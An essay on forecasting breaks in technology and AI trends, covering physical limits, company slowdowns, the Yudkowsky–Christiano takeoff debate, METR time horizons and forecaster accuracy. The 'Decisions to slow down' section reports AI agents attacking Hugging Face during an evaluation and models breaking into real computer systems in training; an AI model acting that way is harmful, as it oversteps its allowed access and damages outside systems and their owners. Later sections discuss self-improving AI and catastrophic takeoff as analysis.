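A curve doesn't show why a metric has been rising, so a forecaster who knows the cause can sometimes do better than extrapolation. For example, when Farmer and Lafond wrote, fuel made up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and coal cost about the same, after inflation, as in 1890. If coal stayed at that price and plants burned it no more efficiently, the total cost could have fallen by only 60% even if the plants were free. Typical plants turned about a third of the coal's energy into electricity. Doubling that share would be a spectacular feat of engineering, and it would halve the fuel cost of each unit of electricity, the same proportional drop that solar modules achieved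 in about seven and a half years.

Alexander makes a similar point about aircraft. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, the last of which reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. A good engineer could have worked out that limit in advance, but it took an economist to foresee that nobody would pay for the next generation of engine.

A constant hazard rate doesn't suit limits like these. For example, if Epoch AI's growth rates hold, the largest AI training run's share of new chips doubles every year. This limit is unlikely to break the trend while the share is small, but the trend can't continue once the share reaches 100%. The forecaster doesn't need a precise starting figure, because a share of 4% instead of 1% brings the limit only two years closer. In general, the faster a metric grows, the less an error in its ceiling changes the date of the break.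 If a metric doubles every seven months, a tenfold error in the ceiling moves the date by just under two years.

A supply limit can break a trend indirectly by slowing the growth of production. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. As long as production grows exponentially, costs also fall at a steady rate over time, and Farmer and Lafond cite an earlier comparison in which Wright's law and a time trend forecast about equally well. If production growth slows, the time trend still predicts that costs will fall at the old pace, while Wright's law predicts a slower decline. Similarly, if AI progress depends on training compute, which it has followed closely for years, slower growth in compute would slow progress too.

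Expert forecasts can be less accurate than extrapolating a trend. According to Farmer and Lafond, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. They suggest that experts copy each other and may have a stake in the answer. A physical limit that anyone can check deserves more trust than an insider's impression that a trend is about to change.

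### Decisions to slow down

In 2026, AI developers began to delay their own work for safety, which no curve fitted to earlier data could include. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI could be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of what it could do in cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, and says that the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI paused the training after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

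Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a similar account. The company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, for several weeks after its models had broken into real computer systems. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August. In April, the company had frozen all changes to its production environments for about a month to repair them, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

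Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said the company would postpone the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller experiments are continuing and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

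*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders can't verify the dates, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training start. It still argues that the schedule changed, because the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus is a legal risk.

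A six-week delay would be almost invisible on a trend line, although Amodei rightly calls it substantial in a race where American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the next model's would be about 21% shorter than without the delay, and METR's uncertainty intervals are many times wider than that. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of the model use it covers. Even if that overhead applied to all of OpenAI's computing, fivefold yearly growth would make it up in about six weeks.

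Repeated delays are more serious because each one adds to the last. Anthropic wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, according to Tech Trenches. Suppose a new generation comes every six months and the full wait delays each one. Generations would then come every eight or nine months, and progress would slow by a quarter to a third. Over ten years, a slowdown of a quarter would amount to 2.5 years of lost progress, more than the typical error of 2.2 years in the first example. The real effect would probably be smaller, since researchers could work with the previous model during the wait.

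The chance of a deliberate slowdown also depends on the metric. OpenAI slowed down when its agents had attacked another company and it had early evidence that Astra might be capable of far more serious attacks. More capable models can do more damage, which gives companies and governments more reason to stop. If that pattern holds, the hazard rate of a slowdown rises with the trend, so the absence of one before 2026 is weak evidence about later years.

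## Expecting a break soon while being confident about the long run

If AI trends break about 0.3 times a year, there is a 59% chance of another break within three years. Some people who expect one are still confident about what AI will be able to do in twenty years. An error in the first few years of a forecast carries through to the end, so these two views may contradict each other, depending on what the forecaster claims to be confident about.

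### A threshold five years away

Suppose a metric will reach a threshold in five years if its trend continues. A forecaster expects a break at the end of year 2, after which progress will be either three times as fast or three times as slow. The remaining progress would have taken three years at the old rate. At triple the speed it takes one year, so the metric reaches the threshold at the end of year 3. At a third of the speed it takes nine years, and the metric reaches the threshold at the end of year 11.

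The forecaster can still be confident that the metric will reach the threshold within twenty years, because progress would have to slow more than sixfold for it to take longer. But the forecaster can no longer be confident that the date will fall within a year of the trend's date, year 5. If the break has an 80% chance of happening and is equally likely to speed progress up or slow it down, the chance of a date between years 4 and 6 is 20%.

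The median date is still year 5, with a 40% chance of an earlier date and a 40% chance of a later one. But the average date is now year 6.6, because the slowdown would delay the date by six years, while the speed-up would bring it forward by only two. Two forecasters who agree about everything could therefore publish dates 1.6 years apart if one reports the median and the other the average.

In general, if the threshold is D years away on trend, the break comes in year b, and progress then takes k times as long, the metric reaches the threshold in year

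b + k(D − b)

Keeping the same break and moving the threshold further away gives:

| Years to the threshold on trend | Date if progress speeds up | Date if progress slows down | Chance of reaching it by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Year 3 | Year 11 | 100% |
| 8 | Year 4 | Year 20 | 100% |
| 15 | Year 6.3 | Year 41 | 60% |

Twenty years is a safe deadline for the nearest threshold because the trend would reach it in five, but it is not safe for a threshold that the trend would reach in fifteen. A forecaster therefore can't defend a long-run claim just by pointing out that twenty years is a long time.

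### Breaks that do little harm to a long-run forecast

Jumps are the easiest kind of break to reconcile with a confident long-run forecast, because a jump moves every later date by the same amount. Someone could be sure that a jump worth up to three years of progress is coming, without knowing its exact size, and still forecast the date of a threshold twenty years away to within three years.

When a break can only speed up progress, a forecaster can be confident about the latest date a threshold will be reached while being very uncertain about the exact date. If the forecaster thinks AI will accelerate AI research by anything from a little to tenfold, starting in year 2, the threshold in the example falls somewhere between year 2.3 and year 5, so "by year 5" is a safe forecast. But the forecaster has to be equally sure that nothing will slow progress down, which is a much stronger claim than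 expecting an acceleration.

Slope changes can also average out if there are enough of them. For example, the next twenty years might consist of five four-year periods, each with its own rate of progress, typically 40% above or below the average. If the rates are independent, fast periods partly cancel slow ones, and the typical error in the average rate over all five is 40%/√5, or about 18%. The forecaster can therefore be more confident about the average pace over twenty years than about the pace in any one period, even though the typical error in the metric's level grows from 1.6 years of progress after one period to 3.6 after five.

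A spread of 40% is realistic because Nordhaus's six growth rates for computing per dollar since 1945, measured on a logarithmic scale, have about that spread around their average. But averaging past rates would have given a poor forecast in 1985. A forecaster then would have had four rates, with a spread of about 29%, and could have expected average growth over the next twenty years to differ from the past average by about 25%. Growth was actually 86% faster than the past average, because it was fast in both decades.

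This happens when slope changes are correlated. If the correlation between any two periods is ρ, the typical error over n periods is the one-period spread times

√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

With a correlation of 0.5 between periods, averaging over five periods reduces a 40% spread only to 31%, and averaging over more can't reduce it below 28%. If each new rate starts from the previous one instead of returning to a long-run average, the error in the average pace grows with time, from 40% over one period to 59% over five. Processor speed behaved more like this after 2003, when each of its three breaks reduced the growth rate further.

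The delay from a plateau does not average out over the long run unless faster progress later makes up for it. If progress has a 4% chance of stopping each year, roughly the rate in AI Impacts' series, it has an 82% chance of continuing for the five years needed to reach the threshold. If plateaus are permanent, a forecaster using that rate can be at most 82% confident that the metric will reach the threshold within twenty years, or ever. Confidence can be only a little higher if plateaus eventually end. For example, a plateau that began in year 2 and lasted 21 years, the average length in those series, would delay the threshold until year 26.

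A hard limit below the threshold has the same effect. Someone who thinks there is a 15% chance of such a limit can't be more than 85% confident of passing the threshold by any date, however late.

### A break in a known direction

A forecaster who expects a break and knows which way it will go should change the long-run forecast now. Suppose there is an 80% chance that progress will triple in speed in year 2 and a 20% chance that the trend will continue. The metric will reach the threshold in year 3 with 80% probability and in year 5 otherwise. The median date is therefore already year 3, and the forecaster should publish that today rather than publish year 5 and plan to revise it once progress accelerates.

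This follows because a forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. In the example, the chance of reaching the threshold by year 4 is 80% today. Once the forecaster knows whether the break happened, that chance will be either 100%, with probability 80%, or 0%, with probability 20%, which averages to 80%.

A forecaster can still expect to change their mind. The first forecaster, who thinks a speed-up and a slowdown are equally likely, will probably have to move the date a long way but can't yet say in which direction.

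A forecaster can even reasonably think their probability will probably move in a particular direction, if the likely move is small. Take the forecaster who fears a permanent plateau and gives an 82% chance of ever reaching the threshold. Over the next year, there is a 96% chance that progress continues normally and this probability rises to 85%, and a 4% chance that a plateau begins and it drops to zero. Several years of small revisions in the same direction are therefore not enough to show that a forecaster is ignoring the obvious, though several large ones should make people suspicious.

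### A clear outcome and an unclear path

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about almost exactly this problem in September 2021, in an online chat that began with Yudkowsky going through Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds" line by line. Yudkowsky was confident that advanced AI would end in catastrophe but said much less about the years before it. He compared AI to a rocket climbing through the atmosphere, and his more confident claims were about the period after "the turbulence subsides", when AI has gone far beyond human ability.

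He did not expect much warning from economic statistics. World output depends on so many industries, regulations and bottlenecks that he expected it to stay close to its trend until AI became powerful enough to bypass the economy. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano expected Codex's revenue to start below $10 million a year and then double annually.

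Yudkowsky's position passes the coherence test because he was confident about an outcome, not its date. If every path leads to that outcome, a trend break changes only when it happens. Climate scientists can similarly say something about the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. But they know why short-term details don't matter in the long run, and they have tested their models against past climates. The claim that every path leads to the same outcome needs a separate argument, because the near-term record can neither support it nor count against it.

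Christiano repeatedly argued that a view has to predict something before its holder can claim that events support it. He made this argument, for example, when Yudkowsky said that AI developments kept surprising people who thought as Christiano did. Christiano offered to bet on anything related to AI, science or technology, and let Yudkowsky choose the subject. He said it was fine if they agreed about the next few years, but then Yudkowsky shouldn't say in five years that the world had turned out as he described.

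Yudkowsky conceded that he and Christiano would both forecast the near future by extending straight lines while there were any to extend. Yudkowsky expected business as usual until a sudden end, while Christiano expected smooth growth that eventually became overwhelming. Their forecasts could look the same for years. The two eventually found that they gave different odds on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

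Christiano's view also combined a break with long-run confidence. He expected AI to make AI research twice as fast, then perhaps twice as fast again after six months, and again after three. If the first doubling took a year and each one took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into two years. He was confident, though not overwhelmingly, that a gradual version of this was more likely than a sudden one. He gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff under his definition, and 10–20% to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky had in mind.

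### Thresholds and feedback

Yudkowsky's best argument for a sudden change was that a small, smooth change in an input can have an abrupt effect. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron causes some average number of new ones. If a million neutrons multiply by 0.999 in each generation, about 45 are left after 10,000 generations. If they multiply by 1.001, there are about 22 billion. An engineer plotting the multiplication factor would see a change of only 0.2%. Yudkowsky thought AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold, with a mediocre version appearing only a month, or even an hour, before a great one.

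Christiano accepted that AI would eventually do the research itself, but argued that it should overtake humans when it becomes roughly as fast as they are, well before it can double its abilities in ten seconds. If humans are doubling AI's capabilities every year, an AI that can do so every eleven months is already ahead, and people will notice it long before doubling takes ten seconds.

The reactor comparison depends on the length of a generation. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles in 693 generations, which takes very little time when each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If each generation of AI takes six months, the same factor would double its capabilities in about 350 years. An explosion requires either a factor well above 1 or much shorter generations. Yudkowsky thought both could happen quickly, because an AI might rewrite itself or run on far more computers.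 Christiano's reply is therefore convincing if AI crosses the threshold slowly, but less so if a new design skips most of the range.

Yudkowsky thought such designs were common in history and in biology. He pointed out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. AI companies are trying to make their models useful, so he expected them to find the intermediate steps and sell them.

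### What Go and Atari added

Much of the disagreement was about how often skipped steps had already happened in AI. In the next instalment, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed DeepMind's Go programs, which Yudkowsky considered an obvious break. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012, which meant 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano subtracted at least two years for faster hardware and some more for ratings that came from programs playing against themselves. He first estimated that DeepMind was about five years ahead of the competition, but raised this to about ten by the end of the discussion.

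That is a big concession, since ten years is the smallest jump AI Impacts counts. Christiano attributed the jump to how little effort had gone into Go before, when a few individuals had written most of the programs, and then a large company spent far more than any of them. He expected AI research as a whole to attract enormous investment before it became dangerous, leaving no easy ten-year gains for one team to find.

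Yudkowsky doubted that investors are so reliable. Share prices were then falling over the troubled Chinese property company Evergrande, which he had been reading about for several weeks. He saw no reason to expect AI companies to invest early enough to smooth out progress if financial markets, with many participants and few barriers to entry, could react so late. Christiano noted that the market had fallen only 1.5% after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks, but did not say what he concluded from this.

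His argument also depends on how broadly one defines a field. Heavier-than-air flight was a small field when the Wright brothers entered it, but flight in general, which included balloons and airships, was not. After a surprise, someone can nearly always describe the winning approach as a field that nobody else was working on.

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky's debate turned to EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. The writer Gwern estimated that DeepMind's earlier program, MuZero, would have needed about four times as many frames to do as well. Yudkowsky said that, if the result held up, it falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI.

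Christiano disagreed. He guessed that earlier programs had improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain was not astonishing, and few people had worked on learning from so little play. Even if DeepMind had made a similar effort and failed, he would have given a new project a 10–20% chance of making big progress. Because events with a 10% probability should happen fairly often, pointing to the ones that did happen proves little.

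A small calculation supports him. If Christiano gives each of ten projects a 10% chance of a large jump and Yudkowsky gives each a 30% chance, then each jump favours Yudkowsky by a factor of 3, and each project without a jump favours Christiano by a factor of about 1.3. Someone who starts at even odds and sees one jump in the ten projects should end up 76% confident in Christiano's estimate. Seeing three should leave them 82% confident in Yudkowsky's. The EfficientZero result can't settle the matter without a count of the projects that made ordinary progress.

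Yudkowsky answered this well too. In October he had posted a graph of record AI results as slight evidence for Christiano. He said that if a jump on a neglected benchmark doesn't count against Christiano, steady progress on unprofitable benchmarks shouldn't count in Christiano's favour. Christiano replied only that most things people work hard on improve gradually, and that he would rather make predictions in advance. He said it would seriously trouble him if an important application came from a clever idea in a field with few people. For example, he would be truly surprised if the Atari result turned out to be crucial to robotics.

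### Shulman's warning sign

The researcher Carl Shulman agreed with Christiano about jumps, and said AI Impacts' data had made him more confident that they are rare, especially in metrics that matter to large industries. But he also thought broadly human-level AI would lead to an explosive improvement in AI within a year, with a great deal of economic value appearing beforehand.

In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Yudkowsky asked Shulman what would show that the view that AI progress will be sudden was right. They settled on something close to an observable sign, a huge kink in the graphs of AI's errors on programming or on problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics contest. The kink would have to come from a single discovery much more important than the transformer, the design behind modern language models, rather than from more spending. Yudkowsky agreed that this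 was much more likely if his view was right, but he did not predict it for the next three years. He thought its probability would rise as the end approached.

OpenAI released o1-preview almost exactly three years later, and the acceleration that followed was strongest in programming and mathematics. This was the right kind of event in the right fields, but it was too small to count. The jump of about 4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index equalled roughly half a year of earlier progress, compared with the ten years that Christiano accepted for Go. The faster slope afterwards also came partly from spending more on reinforcement learning, which Shulman had ruled out. Christiano's side can fairly say that the sign has not appeared, although Yudkowsky never promised that it would by then.

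### Starting from a base rate

The other participants tried to find out why the two sides disagreed so strongly. In a discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, questioned whether past technologies were any guide at all. He imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that new physics would one day allow bombs able to destroy a city. Whether the first such bomb would also destroy the world is a question about physics, and the history of ships and buildings is almost no help in answering it. He thought the effect of the first AI with general intelligence likewise depends on how intelligence works, and the only known example of general intelligence is humans, who took over the planet.

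Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the history still provides a starting point. If one technology in twenty had an immediate and enormous effect, he would start with a 5% chance that a new one will, and adjust that as he learned more. Learning that a bomb used entirely new physics would be a good reason to raise it. He saw no equivalent reason for AI, because he was not convinced that general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks already do.

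Both positions allow for updating, so the disagreement is about how strong the evidence from human intelligence is. Someone who starts with a 5% probability that AI will be sudden, and considers that evidence ten times as likely in that case as otherwise, ends up at 34%, close to Christiano's figure for a fast takeoff. Reaching 90% would require evidence 171 times as likely. Bensinger said he could understand someone who gave Yudkowsky's scenario 25% and found 90% absurd, but he was puzzled by an argument that went straight from the efficiency of AI research to 5%.

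### How far new evidence should move a distant date

A forecaster's revisions are a good test of what they really believe about breaks. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the result that surprised Cotra in early 2026, is a useful example. The previous leader, released two and a half months earlier, had a time horizon of about five hours. At a seven-month doubling time, a horizon of 2,000 hours was 60.5 months away at that point, and so about 58 months away when Opus 4.6 came out. The same measurement supports very different new dates:

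| What the forecaster thinks happened | Months until 2,000 hours | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error, with no real break | About 58 | None |
| A jump, then the old seven-month doubling time | 52 | 6 months earlier |
| A jump, and a new four-month doubling time | 30 | 28 months earlier |

Any of these revisions can be reasonable. But it is inconsistent to call the result a one-off jump and bring the date forward by more than two years, or to call it a lasting acceleration and bring the date forward by only six months.

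Forecasters who already expected an acceleration should revise their dates less on seeing evidence of one than forecasters who didn't. Suppose a threshold is five years away at the old rate. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, which would shorten the wait to 2.6 years if it applied to the whole field and lasted. A forecaster who had given such an acceleration a 50% chance already expected an average wait of 3.8 years. Raising that probability to 85% because of the estimate shortens the average to 3.0 years, a change of about ten months. A forecaster who had ruled out an acceleration and now fully accepts it has to shorten the expected wait by almost two and a half years.

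Christiano told Yudkowsky that his own forecast would look wrong if AI transformed the world in 2025, and that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year. He also predicted that AI would double the overall pace of AI research before anything more dramatic happened. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, which looks a lot like what he predicted. The match is weaker for the field as a whole, and AI is only part of the cause of the speedup.

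Under Christiano's model, the METR result should make forecasters more confident that the change will be gradual, and those who had expected this stage later should also move their dates earlier. He suggested that another doubling might then take about six months, so his model can be tested fairly soon. The result should change Yudkowsky's view much less. He told Christiano in their first exchange that his view allowed for useful systems before a sudden change, so he could accept METR's estimate without changing his mind about how AI development ends.

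## Whether predicting breaks has beaten extending the trend

By early 2026, METR's time horizon had grown for seven years without a visible slowdown. Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that one might already have begun. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to METR's figures for 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025:

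h(t) = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ₁t + δ₂)))

The time horizon h rises faster and faster until it reaches half of the ceiling γ, and then more and more slowly. The best fit put this inflection point on 6 June 2025, when the leading models could do tasks of about two hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of about four hours.

That ceiling was already too low when the paper appeared. The newest model in the paper's data was GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from 19 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out later that month with a horizon of about five hours. Cotra used its score in a forecast dated 14 January, almost four weeks before the paper. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and even the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

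The paper also has a more complicated model, which has held up better:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

B is the capability of the base model and R is the contribution of reasoning. Each follows its own sigmoid, and R is zero for models without reasoning. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

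Early 2026 was therefore a poor test of the two-part model. Starting from five hours and doubling every seven months gives 6.4 hours by the date of Opus 4.6, which is about half of METR's central estimate but within its interval. METR's November update still showed a doubling time of four months, which is evidence against the flattening, but only about one doubling's worth.

### What survives of the argument

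Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They also said that continued exponential growth was plausible. The version for the machine learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but states the same aim.

Ge and colleagues' own curve is fragile. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, and found an inflection far in the future. METR's trend line minimises errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the time horizon itself, so models with horizons of seconds or a few minutes hardly matter, and the eight models released from September 2024 onwards determine most of the curve's shape. By this measure the sigmoid's squared error is about a twelfth of the exponential's, but Ge and colleagues concede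 that the comparison is unfair because METR minimised errors in the logarithm. Including Opus 4.5 would probably also have moved the inflection later.

The paper was right that the data could not rule out a plateau. But the forecast's sensitivity to one model and one choice of error measure justified a wide range in both directions, not making a plateau the central forecast.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* treats the plots of the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon as essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, so whether growth is "exponential" depends partly on the choice of axis. But the sigmoid's four-hour ceiling is wrong on any axis once a model can do twelve-hour tasks.

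The paper is most useful for explaining what keeps a trend going. Ge and colleagues prove that if capability is the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections, it grows exponentially at first, then by smaller and smaller factors, and levels off after the last inflection. This is close to Kurzweil's argument about successive technologies, except that the growth eventually ends. On this view, someone who extends METR's line assumes that another advance as large as reasoning will arrive in time to continue the trend. The curve can't show whether it will, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field.

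### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra expected progress to accelerate but still seems to have underestimated its pace. On 14 January, she forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would exceed about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40.

A simple extrapolation that day from Opus 4.5's five hours would have given about 18 hours by the end of December if the figure doubled every seven months, or about 49 if it doubled every four. Her median was much closer to 18.

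A month later, after Opus 4.6, she guessed in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that the figure would be over 100 hours. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR had few long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. She relied more on the results on individual tasks. Of METR's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably.

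Going from 12 hours in February to 100 by the end of December requires a doubling every three and a half months. A doubling every four months would give about 78 hours, more than three times Cotra's January median. METR may never settle which forecast was closest, since Cotra doubted that her colleagues there could build long enough tasks by the end of the year.

### Short-run surveys

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025 with results at the end of that year. The starting scores here include those of OpenAI's o3, then newly announced, where available.

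| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

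The forecasters did well on benchmarks overall. They were furthest off on Cybench, where their predictions were too low. Some had ignored the existing trend and argued only that the tasks were hard, while others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might alarm people. On SWE-bench Verified, many forecasters guessed too high. They expected the top score to climb quickly towards the benchmark's limit, but it stopped at 81%, even though 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in Epoch AI's own runs.

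Extending the revenue trend also underestimated growth. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. The starting figure was out of date, but tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, still gives only $19.2 billion.

Most of these respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These optimists about AI progress made no better forecasts than the rest.

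The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a broader panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

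This sounds worse than it is. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, whereas a score of 14% means about two. Each of the earlier leaders had solved a different one, so together they had already solved three.

### A slowdown hidden in two forecasts

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The baseline was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public.

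Doubling every seven months from the survey's launch also gives 3.4 hours, so the experts' forecast almost exactly matched the long-run extrapolation, whether or not they calculated it. Doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the progress that the seven-month trend projected for a year had appeared in under three weeks, partly because METR's results appear some time after the models they describe.

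The panel's forecasts for later years depart much further from the trend. The seven-month trend puts the 80% horizon at eight hours in September 2027, but the median expert gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so the expert forecast implies a doubling time of about three years after 2026. Superforecasters gave 2028, which implies one of well over a year. Both groups were in effect predicting a large trend break, though they probably didn't think of it that way.

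### Todd's scoring

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed about 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026). He judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. In his view, only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

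Todd had also joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, so he could score himself:

| Question | Others' forecast | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Well below Todd's on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | About 3 hours by spring 2026 |
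| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | Interval included the result | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The superforecasters' revenue forecast is for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Todd's is for frontier AI in general. Todd thinks his forecast may turn out too high. The 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro also conflicts with the institute's 33%, a difference of three problems on a 15-problem test.

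Todd counts three of his formal forecasts as within his intervals and two as misses, both much too slow. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points and too little in ratios. A score of 2% that doubles every year reaches 32% in four years, while one that gains two points a year reaches only 10%. (The doubling has to stop well before 100%.)

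Even a generous extrapolation would have underestimated revenue. If revenue had kept growing from $30.4 billion at its 2025 rate of 4.8-fold a year, it would have reached about $76 billion by the end of July 2026, compared with the $100 billion that Todd reports.

His ranking of the groups is less certain than the direction of their errors. The article doesn't measure every group's error the same way, and the institute's medians for the 80% horizon hardly differ between experts and superforecasters. The institute also ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants and 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters did equally well overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so forecasters aren't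 always too cautious about technology.

Todd is rather kind to company leaders. He says that what they expected in six months happened in six to 18, so their forecasts could be too fast by a factor of three. His own forecast that FrontierMath scores would reach 97% in 2030 was too slow by a factor of four or five. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. The Glittering Eye's *Why Was He Wrong?* quotes a Futurism article that said, when the six months were up, that the prediction had not come true, while noting how hard it is to measure who writes most code.

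Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes a rapid takeoff. However, the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It projected a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

Some of the biggest forecasting errors had little to do with trends. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems. Todd put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, though mathematicians may need years to validate it. Forecasters had no series of partly solved Millennium problems to extend, so they had to judge how far success on problems with known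 answers would carry over to unsolved ones.

### Solar power, birth rates and airspeed

Astral Codex Ten gives two older examples of forecasters who kept expecting a trend to flatten. The International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing at the same rate. The United Nations projected in country after country that the decline in birth rates would soon slow, but the decline continued.

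A forecast like this can look reasonable each year and still be very wrong in the long run. If annual solar additions grow by 25% a year, a forecast of no growth is 20% too low after one year. After ten years, actual additions are more than nine times the forecast.

The forecasters were right that neither trend could last forever. Birth rates can't fall below zero, and South Korea's may have stopped falling in 2025. But they were wrong to think that because the trends had limits, they would slow right away.

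By contrast, extending the trend would have failed for the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since 1976. A forecast made that year by extending the record's earlier rise would have been too high ever since.

Whether the people who expected a stop deserve credit depends on the probabilities they gave. Suppose a trend continues for nine years and stops in the tenth, and three forecasters give the chance of a stop each year. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 for a stop, 0 for none). Summed over the ten years, a lower score is better. The forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.9, slightly better than the one who always says 0%, who scores 1.0, and much better than the one who always says 50%, who scores 2.5.

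### Why the record flatters fast forecasts

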